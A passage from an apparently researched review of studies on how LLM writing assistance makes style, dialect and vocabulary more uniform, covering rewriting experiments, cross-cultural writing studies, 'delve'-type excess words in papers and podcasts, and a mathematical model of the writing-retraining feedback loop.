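| GPT-3.5 | Use the best syntax and grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3 | Rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3 | Use the best syntax and grammar | +23% | −24% |

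(Calculated from the paper's rounded variances.)

The paper reports a loss of 21 to 50%, a slightly narrower range than the one in the table. The variance fell in eleven of the twelve combinations, and the fall was statistically significant in ten. The exception was Llama 3, which made the abstracts more varied when it corrected their grammar. GPT-3.5 reduced the variance under all twelve instructions the researchers tried, including a request to make the text read more naturally.

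The LLMs mostly kept the meaning. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, 87% of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95. But the style could change a lot. When asked to sound academic, GPT-3.5 described a narrator who was strapped to a chair but could still twist as having "limited torsional mobility of the torso".

The complexity score is a narrow measure of style. An LLM's edits could remove every Scottish word from a Scottish writer's text without changing its score. The three LLMs are also old, and newer ones may edit more or less heavily.

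### What a text still reveals about its writer

Sourati and colleagues also tested whether rewriting a text hides its writer's traits. They used speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, 2,348 student essays, essays by 57 people reacting to the news, and Facebook posts by about 2,700 people. They knew the politicians' age, gender and party, and the other writers had filled in questionnaires on their personality, empathy or moral values. The researchers trained classifiers, programs that sort texts into groups, to predict these traits from the original texts, then ran the same classifiers on the rewritten versions.

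| Trait | Score on originals | Score on rewritten texts | Score from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Gender | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Political party | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Personality | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Empathy | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Moral values | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

(The score is F1, which combines two kinds of accuracy. A perfect classifier scores 1.)

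After AI rewriting, the classifiers' scores for identifying writers' traits fell by six percentage points on average. Rewriting removed between a third and a half of their advantage over random guessing for most traits, and about 85% of it for age. The classifiers also more often mistook writers for older people, men, Democrats, or people with strong moral concerns but less empathy.

These classifiers had learned only from the originals. One trained on rewritten texts might find new clues, so the experiment may overstate how much information the LLMs removed. Sourati and colleagues therefore also measured known links between wording and traits directly:

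| Link | Correlation in originals | Correlation after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Words about the future and age | −0.090 | −0.037 |
| Words about friends and valuing loyalty | 0.075 | 0.060 |
| Pronouns and extraversion | 0.064 | 0.055 |
| Negative-emotion words and neuroticism | 0.190 | 0.199 |
| Religious words and valuing purity | 0.206 | 0.211 |

The paper treats the first three links as weakened because their correlations were no longer statistically significant after rewriting, and the last two as surviving because theirs still were. This makes some tiny changes look important. The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists the link between pronouns and extraversion first among those weakened, although the correlation fell by only 0.009.

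The evidence is better for age, where the link weakened by more than half. The gap between male and female politicians' use of negative-emotion words also shrank, from 0.25 to 0.09 standard deviations. The gap in social words, which was larger to begin with, shrank only from 0.36 to 0.28. Weak links generally faded more than strong ones.

Losing such clues makes it harder for a company or government to profile people from their posts, but it can also hide signs of illness. In their opinion paper on homogenisation, Sourati and colleagues point out that early signs of Alzheimer's disease include missing function words, repetition and misspellings, all of which an LLM would tidy up.

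### Published writing since ChatGPT

If many people polish their texts this way, published writing should become more alike. Sourati and colleagues looked for this in 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 computer science abstracts from 2018 to 2024 (2023 for the news). In all three collections, the variance in complexity started to fall, or fell faster, after ChatGPT's release. Average complexity rose over the same period.

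ChatGPT can't be the only cause, because the abstracts had been converging since 2018. The news articles show a sharp drop right at ChatGPT's release, probably too early for many local reporters to have been using it. A change in the news site or its contributors could also explain the drop.

The researchers used a detection program to estimate what share of each month's texts an LLM had written. This share predicted later changes in variance for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for the news. The Reddit result is fragile because the statistical model estimated about 40 quantities from about 60 months of data. The program is best at detecting text written entirely by an LLM, so it may miss many texts that a person drafted and an LLM polished, the kind the rewriting experiment examined.

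### Indian and American writers with the same assistant

The rewriting experiment involved no live writers, who might have rejected the changes. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, ran an experiment at Cornell University with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. All had lived their whole lives in one of these countries. Each wrote four short pieces in English, of at least 50 words:

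1. their favourite food
2. their favourite celebrity or public figure
3. their favourite festival or holiday
4. an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave

Thirty-six of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, received suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed. Each suggestion was at most ten words long, and the writer could accept it by pressing a key.

The suggestions saved both groups time. The Indians averaged 180 seconds per piece with suggestions and 278 without, a saving of 35%. The Americans averaged 161 seconds with suggestions and 232 without, a saving of 30%. The difference between the two savings was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract reports greater efficiency gains for Americans, but this is true only of the gain per accepted suggestion. The Indians accepted a larger share of the suggestions (25% against 19%), and AI text made up 53%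 of their writing, compared with 42% for the Americans.

Agarwal and colleagues measured how similar the pieces were by converting each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style. The average similarity between Indian and American pieces on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Pieces from the same country also became more alike, but by less.

To see which group's writing had shifted, the researchers compared pairs in which only one writer had used AI. With AI, the Indians' writing was 0.22 standard deviations closer to the Americans' unassisted writing, and the Americans' writing was 0.12 closer to the Indians' unassisted writing. Both shifts are small, and the significance tests overstate how certain they are because they treat thousands of pairs of texts from 118 people as independent.

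The leave emails didn't mention dishes or festivals that could reveal where the writer was from. A classifier could still tell Indian from American emails 83% of the time when people wrote without AI. When they wrote with AI, its accuracy fell to 60%, little better than the 55% it would have scored by always answering "Indian".

Cultural detail also changed. An Indian participant writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows, while one who used AI wrote more about sweets, gifts, family gatherings and happiness. A participant writing about biryani without AI mentioned the Malabar style, nutmeg and date chutney, while another who used AI praised its "rich flavors and spices". These selected examples come from different people and illustrate the kind of change, but they don't show how common it was.

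There is less evidence that AI changed what people chose to write about. GPT-4o always suggested Christmas first as the favourite festival, but Indians chose it about as often with AI (5 of 36) as without (3 of 24). Sushi, one of the two foods it suggested first, appeared in three Indian pieces with AI and none without. Among Indians, 44% chose an Indian public figure with AI and 54% without, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small.

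By one measure, the suggestions made the vocabulary in each piece by an Indian writer more varied, even as the pieces became more like one another. The Indians repeated words more than the Americans when writing without AI, but the difference disappeared when both groups used it.

### Dialects in the conversation

An LLM can also favour the standard form of a language in its answers. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) collected answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to messages in ten varieties of English. The models mostly answered in standard English. Native speakers rated answers to the eight non-standard varieties worse than those to standard American and British English, with 19% more stereotyping and 15% more condescension.

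The problem has persisted in newer models, at least in reasoning tasks. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) repeated an earlier test that gives models the same maths, logic, planning and algorithm problems in standard American English and in African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar. Every model family tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did worse on the African American English versions. Uneven tokenisation doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Yang made nine smaller models read the problems one character at a time, the accuracy gap widened for five and narrowed for four.

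A similar bias exists in German. More than 40% of people in Germany speak a regional dialect. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) paired sentences in seven dialects, such as Bavarian and Alemannic, with standard German ones. Every LLM they tested linked dialect speakers with more negative adjectives and was also biased against them when making decisions about people. Describing someone as a dialect speaker increased the bias more than showing the model a text in dialect.

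Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, measured whether models reply in the variety the user writes in. They wrote 287 requests in standard American English and eight other varieties, including British English, African American English, Nigerian Pidgin and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Their score is 0 if the replies are the same whichever variety the user writes in, and 1 if they differ as much as the requests do. Across five deployed chatbots, scores were at most 0.009 for African American English, 0.09 to 0.21 for British spelling and 0.12 to 0.50 for Nigerian Pidgin. The Pidgin scores show that a chatbot doesn't have to default to standard English.

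A low score isn't always bad, because a chatbot that copies a user's dialect can sound mocking. Kou and colleagues let speakers decide whether they want this. But people who always receive standard English may come to see it as the only proper way to write.

### Why the style converges

Next-token prediction explains part of the pattern. In the Cornell email task, "finds you well" was among the most common suggestions. Almost anyone who types "I hope this email" will get it, because those words very often come next. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) argues that less frequent forms can disappear from models' output in this way.

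Kou and colleagues found that tuning makes a model's style more uniform, based on ten open model families for which every version is published. One of the models, OLMo-2-7B, scored 0.171 for British spelling before tuning, 0.120 after a first stage of training on examples of good answers, and 0.058 after a second stage on pairs of answers with the better one marked. The second stage lowered the score for British spelling in nine of the ten families and the score for informal style in all ten. OLMo-2-7B still answered formal requests formally.

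African American English is nearly absent from replies, probably because the original training data contained little of it. OLMo-2-7B scored only 0.022 for the dialect before any tuning, so tuning had little to remove and can't explain the absence.

Tuning may still favour some varieties over others. Kou and colleagues measured how much the second stage raised the probability of a reply that matched the user's variety. After they adjusted for how likely each reply already was, the second stage favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten model families. Matching the first two varieties involved spelling and matching the other two involved grammar and slang, so social prestige may not explain the difference.

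Human ratings could introduce such a preference, because developers often train a reward model on them and use it to score answers during tuning. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) cites evidence that reward models mark down answers in that dialect, even when the user writes in it. Yang's results are less consistent, since the size of the penalty varied by task and model.

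### From wording to thought

In their opinion paper, published in Trends in Cognitive Sciences in March 2026, Sourati and colleagues argue that LLMs are also making people think alike. Several experiments they cite support parts of this claim:

- **Opinions:** People who wrote with an assistant built to favour or oppose social media tended to adopt its position in their text, and their own views shifted in a later survey.
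- **Ideas:** People who had ChatGPT's help with creative tasks produced more ideas, in more detail, but the ideas were more alike from one person to the next.
- **Memory:** People who wrote with an LLM remembered less of their text and felt less ownership of it than those who wrote alone or used a search engine. Measurements of their brain activity also showed weaker connections between regions.

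The experiment on opinions shows that an assistant can persuade people, but assistants would make a population think alike only if most people used ones with the same slant. The experiment on ideas tests homogenisation more directly because it compared different people's results. Neither shows whether people's thinking stays changed after they stop using the LLM.

The paper also reports that when researchers asked GPT-3.5 survey questions about values 1,000 times, its answers varied much less than those of people from different cultures. This is evidence about the model's default answers and doesn't show what its users come to believe.

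The broadest claims, that LLMs redefine what counts as credible speech or good reasoning, are predictions. So is the idea that LLMs will affect people who don't use them. In Grimmett's University of Southern California article, *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Sourati says that someone surrounded by people who speak and think in a certain way would feel pressure to do the same. This is plausible, but no experiment in the opinion paper measures it for LLMs. The paper also says that researchers lack long-term studies of people who rely on LLMs for writing and reasoning.

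### What second-language writers gain

Some standardisation is useful. In the Cornell experiment, the Indian participants, most of whom were not native English speakers, finished each piece more than a minute and a half faster with AI. Agarwal and colleagues also cite earlier research in which non-native speakers benefited more from suggested phrases than native speakers did. For someone applying for a job in a second language, sounding a little generic may be worth it to write a good letter in half an hour instead of an hour.

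The Indians in this experiment gained speed and a wider vocabulary. A grammar checker found a statistically significant drop in errors only among the Americans, so better grammar was not the main benefit.

A standard style can also protect people from prejudice. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that promoting a standard language can reduce bias against dialects. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) describes a small test in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku guessed writers' occupations from 15 pairs of sentences, each with one version in African American English and one in standard English. It guessed janitor 14 times and software engineer once for the African American English versions, but janitor eight times and software engineer seven times for the standard ones. An applicant whose letter such a model screens would be better off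 having it polished into standard English first, though the prejudice would still harm anyone who sent a letter in dialect.

It is less clear how much readers benefit, because none of these experiments measured whether people understood the polished texts faster or better. An American reader might find a description of Diwali as a time of sweets and gifts easier to follow than one about Laxmi and earthen lamps, but would learn less from it. Testing what readers in both countries remember would help weigh these two effects.

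### Asking for another voice

People can tell a chatbot what style they want, and the models can often write in a wider range of styles than they do by default. When Kou and colleagues asked OLMo-2-7B to reply in the user's variety of English, it used features of African American English at 57% of the rate in authentic texts, compared with 1% by default.

However, LLMs often imitate dialects poorly. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three LLMs with human speakers on seven grammatical features and found that the models did not use the dialect as native speakers do. Fleisig and colleagues found that asking GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to imitate a user's dialect made stereotyping worse. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT-4, asked to put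 an academic abstract into Nigerian English, exaggerated the dialect by adding elements of Nigerian Pidgin. ChatGPT often drifts back to American norms even when writing standard British English.

Asking a model to write in a particular variety of a language takes effort, and that effort falls mainly on people whose variety is not the default. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* raises this objection and argues that developers should improve the training data and tuning instead. An email program that completes sentences automatically may not give users a way to ask. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that such programs could invite users to upload samples of their own writing.

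A model can sometimes adapt its suggestions to a writer's culture from context, without being told to. In an informal check before the Cornell experiment, GPT-4o gave Indian suggestions once the text contained something Indian. A writer who starts with "My favourite festival is Diwali" will therefore get more relevant help than one who stops after "My favourite festival is".

Kou and colleagues tried to improve the default by tuning a small model, OLMo-2-1B, on pairs that rewarded it for using about as much dialect as the user. The model also learned to match dialect features left out of this training, with its score rising from 0.002 to 0.176, and it did not start writing dialect to users of standard English. But it still used some dialect when a dialect speaker asked for a reply in standard English, and the method had little effect on a larger model, Qwen3-8B.

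### One session or a lasting habit

This evidence doesn't show that AI help changes how people write without it. In the rewriting experiment, only the LLMs wrote new text. In the Cornell experiment, each person wrote four short pieces in one sitting, and different people wrote with and without AI. An Indian participant who accepted a bland sentence about Diwali may still mention Laxmi and the lamps when writing without AI.

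The trend in published writing doesn't show whether people's unassisted style is changing either. Texts on Reddit could become more alike because more people paste in an LLM's version, even if everyone's own style stays the same. That would still put more uniform text into future training data, which is enough for the last step of the feedback loop. But the effect on people would be easier to reverse than a change in their own style, since they could go back to writing as before once they stopped using the LLM.

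A better test would collect unassisted writing from the same people before and after they used an assistant for several months, and compare it with writing from a group that had no assistant. Agarwal and colleagues recommend at least comparing each person's writing with and without AI. Researchers would also need to separate the assistant's influence from ordinary learning. If an Indian engineer writes more like an American colleague after a year, the cause could be the assistant, the colleague's emails or both.

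## Chatbot vocabulary in scientific papers and in speech

Early versions of ChatGPT used words such as "delve", "intricate" and "meticulous" far more often than people did. Researchers can search published papers and recorded conversations for these words to see how far an LLM's wording has spread and whether people now use it unaided.

### Counting excess words

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, searched 15.1 million abstracts (summaries) of biomedical papers from 2010 to 2024. Their method resembles the way researchers estimated deaths from Covid, by comparing the deaths in a year with the number expected from earlier years. For each word, they:

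1. calculated the share of abstracts containing it in 2021 and in 2022
2. projected an expected share for 2024, q, by adding twice the rise from 2021 to 2022 to the 2022 share (if the word was becoming rarer, they kept the 2022 share)
3. counted the actual share in 2024, p
4. calculated the gap, p − q, and the ratio, p/q

Suppose a word appears in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.2% in 2022. If that rise of 0.2 percentage points a year continued, its expected share in 2024 would be 1.6%. If the actual share is 4.8%, the gap is 3.2 points and the ratio is 3. The ratio is better for picking out rare words, and the gap is better for common ones. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, while the much more common "potential" had a gap of 5.2 points.

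If LLMs caused the whole gap for "potential", they must have processed at least 5.2% of abstracts. The true share would be higher, because many LLM-edited abstracts don't contain the word and others would have contained it anyway. Counting abstracts that contain any word from a group raises this minimum. The gap was 13.6 percentage points for a group of 291 rarer style words and 13.4 for a group of ten common words, such as "crucial" and "notably". Kobak and colleagues averaged the two and concluded that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

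Ordinary changes in fashion are unlikely to explain a gap this large. From 2013 to 2019, no word had a gap above one point. Covid produced 190 excess words in 2021, nearly all subject-matter terms such as "respiratory". In 2024 there were 454, mostly verbs and adjectives that could appear in a paper on any topic.

The minimum was about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. It was also about 20% in computational fields, and 41% for computational papers from China. It was 7% for the journals *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* combined. These figures may not reflect real differences in use, because native speakers may use LLMs just as often but be better at spotting and deleting unnatural words.

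### Nine papers in ten

Two of the same researchers have since refined the method. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) divide the gap by 1 − q, the share of texts that would not have contained the word without LLMs. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", compared with an expected 33%, so LLMs must have processed at least 17/67, or 25%, of the abstracts. With a large set of marker words, nearly every LLM-edited text contains at least one, so the minimum comes close to the true share.

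| Share showing LLM use | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

A paper counts towards the 89% even if an LLM edited only a few of its paragraphs. In passages of equal length, the December estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

These estimates are sensitive to the projected share of papers that would contain the words without LLMs. Holzwarth and colleagues found at least one word from one of their sets in 95% of the 2025 papers. If the expected share was 84%, the formula gives 69% for LLM use. If people's own use of the words had raised the expected share to 88%, the formula gives 58%. Holzwarth and colleagues also cite an estimate of 57% for full papers in 2025, which they consider too low. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers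 Write?* (2026) applied the original gap method to engineering abstracts and got lower figures, 15.3% for 2024 and 26.9% for 2025. But over 70% of respondents in a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley said they used LLMs for help with writing, which makes a high figure believable.

The country figures also seem to show writers becoming more alike:

| First author's country | Papers with a marker word, 2022 | Papers with a marker word, 2025 | Estimated LLM use, 2025 |
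|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly native English speakers | 92% | 96% | 37% |
| All others | 79% | 95% | 72% |
| United Kingdom | 91% | 95% | 28% |
| China | 75% | 97% | 82% |
| South Korea | 72% | 96% | 85% |

The difference between English-speaking and other countries shrank from 13 percentage points to one, which Holzwarth and colleagues call strong linguistic convergence. However, a paper counts if it contains just one of 251 words, and both groups are now close to 100%, so the measure could hardly show a difference even if one remained. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) compared whole texts and found that AI-assisted papers from other countries had moved closer to American ones since 2022. The shift was small, partly because the average similarity was already above 0.8.

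### "Delve" in podcasts

A word count can't show whether a paper's author or an LLM chose "delve", but in unrehearsed conversation speakers have to choose their own words. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, therefore looked for words characteristic of ChatGPT in speech. The team, led from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, has since expanded the study, and the figures below come from the 2026 version.

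To find the words GPT models favour, Yakura and colleagues had the models polish thousands of texts written before ChatGPT. They scored each word by comparing how often it appeared in the originals and in the polished versions, and "delve" scored highest. They then estimated how often people would have said each word without ChatGPT, using a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other words whose combined use closely matched that word's use over the six years before ChatGPT's release. They left out of this mix any words that GPT models favoured or avoided, and close synonyms of the word being studied, since people who start saying "delve" may say "explore" less.

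They first tried this on 360,445 academic talks posted on YouTube by research institutions. After ChatGPT's release, "delve", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous" all rose above their synthetic controls. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that "significant" was becoming more common in 1,000 machine learning conference presentations. But academics often speak from notes, which an LLM may have written.

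Yakura and colleagues then turned to podcasts, keeping 824,634 episodes that seemed to be spontaneous conversation. The table shows how far the share of episodes containing "delve" was above or below its synthetic control:

| Podcast category | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
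| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

The early rise was clearest in science and technology, where the 95% interval was 22 to 63%. In sports podcasts, "delve" was 7% below its control.

The pattern extended beyond one word. Of the 36 words that GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly, and eight became less common, two of them clearly. Use of this group typically peaked about 50% above the control. The researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on various earlier dates and found no similar change.

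### Twenty words in 17 podcasts

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) did a smaller study at Florida State University, *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, using 1,326 episodes of 17 popular science and technology podcasts. The episodes contained 22.1 million words, with equal numbers from before and after 2022. The researchers tracked 34 words that earlier research had linked to LLMs, 20 of which occurred in the podcasts, and compared them with 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve".

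The 20 words became about 23% more common on average, and the synonyms about 3%, which could be chance. Fourteen of the 20 rose and six fell. These are some of them:

| Word | Uses per million words, before 2022 | Uses per million words, after 2022 | Approximate number of uses, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| surpass | 1.5 | 3.5 | 15 and 41 |
| boast | 0.8 | 2.0 | 9 and 23 |
| delve | 2.9 | 4.3 | 31 and 50 |
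| align | 18.8 | 25.6 | 197 and 296 |
| crucial | 19.1 | 14.4 | 200 and 166 |

(The last column is calculated from the paper's rates and word totals.)

The rise in "delve" was about as large as in the Max Planck study, but with so few uses it was not statistically significant. "Align" may have risen because guests talked more about aligning AI with human values, as Anderson and colleagues point out. The mix of podcasts also changed. The numbers of episodes were equal but the numbers of words were not, and Lex Fridman's interviews, many of them about technology, grew from 21% of the words to 31%. Because the study has only two periods, it also can't show whether a word was already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Anderson and colleagues say that many of these words were, at least in writing, and that LLMs may have amplified the change.

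### Speaking or reading aloud

Both teams tried to exclude speech read from a script that an LLM might have written. Anderson and colleagues listened to a sample episode of each podcast. They acknowledge that some scripted advertisements and prepared questions remain, and even a few of these could noticeably change the count for a word such as "boast", which occurs only 23 times.

Yakura and colleagues used two automatic filters. The first required at least two speakers and four exchanges in a ten-minute stretch. The second used the sound of the speech to classify it as spontaneous or not. It was trained on people's ratings of hesitations, repetitions and filler words in sample recordings, and was right about 90% of the time on new recordings.

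These filters should remove most fully scripted episodes but could miss short scripted passages. The program checked only the middle twelve and a half minutes of each episode, and hosts are most likely to read from a script at the start and end. An episode counted as containing "delve" if anyone said it once. If 2% of episodes would have included the word anyway, it would take fewer than one extra host in a hundred reading it from an AI-written introduction to produce a 44% rise. Counting only words from the part the program checked would help show whether scripted passages explain the rise.

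The team's experiment gives better evidence that people pick up words from a chatbot. In a picture game, 496 people read a chatbot's descriptions of images and then described the images aloud. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to use one word, chosen at random, from each of several pairs, such as "mug" and "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new images without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 of them had noticed anything about its vocabulary.

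People copy words from human conversation partners, so they probably sometimes copy a chatbot's too. The experiment lasted one session and used everyday words participants already knew. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) found a weaker effect in conversations between people. Its 97 participants were 16% more likely to use words they had heard from an AI, even after the AI had left. Neither experiment followed people for months, so it is unknown whether the change lasts, as is also the case for writing.

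### More words or fewer

Even if people pick up chatbot words, their language may not become less varied. Someone who used to say only "explore" and now sometimes says "delve" has a larger vocabulary. The synonyms that Anderson and colleagues tracked did not decline overall, and Yakura and colleagues found no fall in the use of words that ChatGPT avoids. In podcasts, then, the new words seem to have supplemented the old ones more than replaced them. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026), a theoretical paper on language change, accepts that the words ChatGPT favours became more common in speech but says this does not show that the population's language is converging.

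Most studies of total vocabulary in scientific writing find no loss. Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues (2026), in *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts*, analysed abstracts from the preprint site arXiv and found that the number of different words grew faster after 2023 than before. Their statistical model adjusts for the year but not for the amount of text, and more papers would add more different words. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) avoids this problem by counting the different words in 50-word stretches of text. In computer science, this measure rose from 2015, slowed around 2020 to 2022 and began rising again in 2023. Other fields showed different patterns, and the paper concludes that scientific language has not necessarily become more diverse.

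*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) found a similar rise in Korean. Abstracts of about the same length had an average of 89 different words in 2022 and 98 in 2026. The number varied as much between abstracts as before, so the whole range had shifted towards the even more varied vocabulary of abstracts drafted by an LLM.

Students' vocabulary, by contrast, may have become less varied. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) reports that distinct words fell from 61.7% to 57.7% of all words in essays for an online course after ChatGPT's release. Longer texts repeat more words, so longer essays could also lower this figure.

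Texts can become more alike even as the vocabulary in each one grows richer, as with the Indian writers in the Cornell experiment, because everyone may be adding the same words. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found that 59.3% of the papers using "delve" in 2024 also used "underscore", compared with 1.3% in 2022. "Underscore" became about twelve times as common over those years, but that alone would have raised the share to only about 15%, so the two words are increasingly being used together.

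*More of the same?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) compared over 26,000 papers in eight fields with a fixed number of papers from the preceding five years, looking for passages that were close in meaning but not copied. On average, 0.43% of a paper's text matched from 2015 to 2020. This reached 1.34% in 2025, when a quarter of papers had at least one matching passage. The rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT, so LLMs can't have started it, although they may have sped it up.

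*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that computer science abstracts that closely resembled another abstract showed more signs of LLM use than the rest. LLMs may make abstracts more alike, but researchers in crowded fields may also both write similar abstracts and use LLMs more. These counts can't show how such similarity might build up over repeated rounds of writing and training.

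### Dropping the telltale words

Writers can quickly abandon words associated with chatbots. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked word frequencies in 1.29 million arXiv abstracts from 2018 to 2024. "Delve", "intricate", "realm" and similar words began to decline in April 2024, just after researchers publicly identified them as signs of ChatGPT. The decline began before the May release of GPT-4o, the newer OpenAI model that some researchers had credited for it. The more ordinary words "significant" and "additionally" kept rising in frequency, and "is" and "are" kept falling, as expected if authors were still using LLMs but removing words that might reveal it.

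Newer models also use different words. When Yakura and colleagues had GPT-3.5 revise arXiv abstracts, the odds of "delve" appearing were about 380 times as high as in the originals. They were 40 times as high with GPT-4o and lower than in the originals with GPT-5. The later fall of "delve" in podcasts could therefore come from speakers avoiding it, from their hearing and reading it less, or from both. However, "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their synthetic controls.

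LLMs may still influence writing after a marker word disappears. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) notes that other signs of LLM use kept growing through 2024 as authors dropped the best-known words. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) examined more than 600,000 abstracts and found wider changes, including longer words and lower scores on standard readability formulas. Other causes, such as translation tools and changing conventions, may have contributed.

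Ordinary changes in word use can also be large. In Anderson and colleagues' podcasts, 24 of the 87 synonyms changed by 30% or more, some of them probably by chance. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) provides a better comparison, using 3.8 million answers from the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. Use of 56 words that LLMs overuse rose about 14% above its earlier trend. Among 1,000 lists of equally common ordinary words, the largest rise was about 7%. The LLM words rose about twice as much as that, a clear difference but far smaller than the factor of 28 that "delves" reached in biomedical abstracts.

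The rise on Stack Exchange was also uneven. Use of the LLM words rose about 29% relative to matched ordinary words on the third of sites where people edited their answers least, but did not change on the third where they edited most. Liu could not observe who used an LLM, so people on the most-edited sites may have used one less or may have removed its wording before the count.

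## A mathematical model of the feedback loop in writing

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) uses a mathematical model of an imaginary population of writers to work out where repeated rounds of writing and retraining might lead. Word counts show only how writing changed over a few years. In the paper, "linguistic monoculture" means a loss of variation in style between people. The equations describe how people write in one language, not which language they choose.

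### Two writers and one LLM

The equations represent a writer's style as a list of shares that add up to 1, with one share for each linguistic feature. Suppose the only two features are the words "small" and "wee". A writer in Edinburgh prefers "small" 80% of the time, so her preferred style is r₁ = (0.8, 0.2). A writer in Glasgow prefers it 40% of the time, so his is r₂ = (0.4, 0.6). Both use an LLM that writes "small" 90% of the time, so its style is q = (0.9, 0.1).

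In each round, a writer's actual style, p, moves part of the way towards a target:

new p = (1 − α)p + α[(1 − λ)r + λq]

The target, in square brackets, blends the writer's preferred style with the LLM's. The pull to conform, λ, runs from 0 for a writer who ignores the LLM to 1 for one who copies it. The rate α determines how quickly the writer approaches the target but doesn't change the target itself. With λ = 0.5, the Glasgow writer's target is halfway between 40% and 90%, or 65%. If α is 0.2, he closes a fifth of the remaining gap each round, so his use of "small" rises from 40% to 45%, then 49%, then 52%.

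The writers settle at (0.85, 0.15) and (0.65, 0.35), so the gap between them has halved from 40 percentage points to 20. When everyone has the same λ, every gap shrinks to 1 − λ times its original size.

Thejaswi and colleagues measure diversity by the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between pairs of writers. It is the entropy of the two styles mixed in equal parts, minus the average entropy of the two styles on their own:

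JS(p₁, p₂) = H(mixture) − ½[H(p₁) + H(p₂)]

If two people write identically, mixing their texts adds no variety and the divergence is 0. If they have no features in common, the divergence reaches its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69. The two preferred styles have entropies of 0.500 and 0.673, which average 0.587. Their mixture, (0.6, 0.4), has an entropy of 0.673, so the divergence is 0.673 − 0.587 = 0.086. Once the writers have settled, it falls to 0.027.

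### Retraining the LLM on its users' writing

In the second version, developers regularly retrain the LLM on what the writers produce:

new q = βq + (1 − β) × (average of the writers' styles)

Here β is how much of its old style the LLM keeps. If both writers count equally, the LLM ends up writing "small" 60% of the time, the Edinburgh writer 70% and the Glasgow writer 50%. Each writer's rate is again halfway between their own preference and the LLM's rate, and the LLM's rate is the average of theirs.

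Retraining has moved the common norm from 90% to 60%, but the writers are still 20 points apart. The divergence is a little lower, at 0.021, only because it gives a gap near the middle of the scale less weight than the same gap near the end. Thejaswi and colleagues prove that whenever everyone has the same λ, retraining doesn't change the final distances between writers.

The LLM's original preference for "small" disappears completely instead of growing with each round. It has no effect on where the LLM ends up, because the equations assume that a retrained LLM reproduces exactly the mix of forms in its training data. Real LLMs tend to favour the more common form, and an LLM that did so here would settle above 60%.

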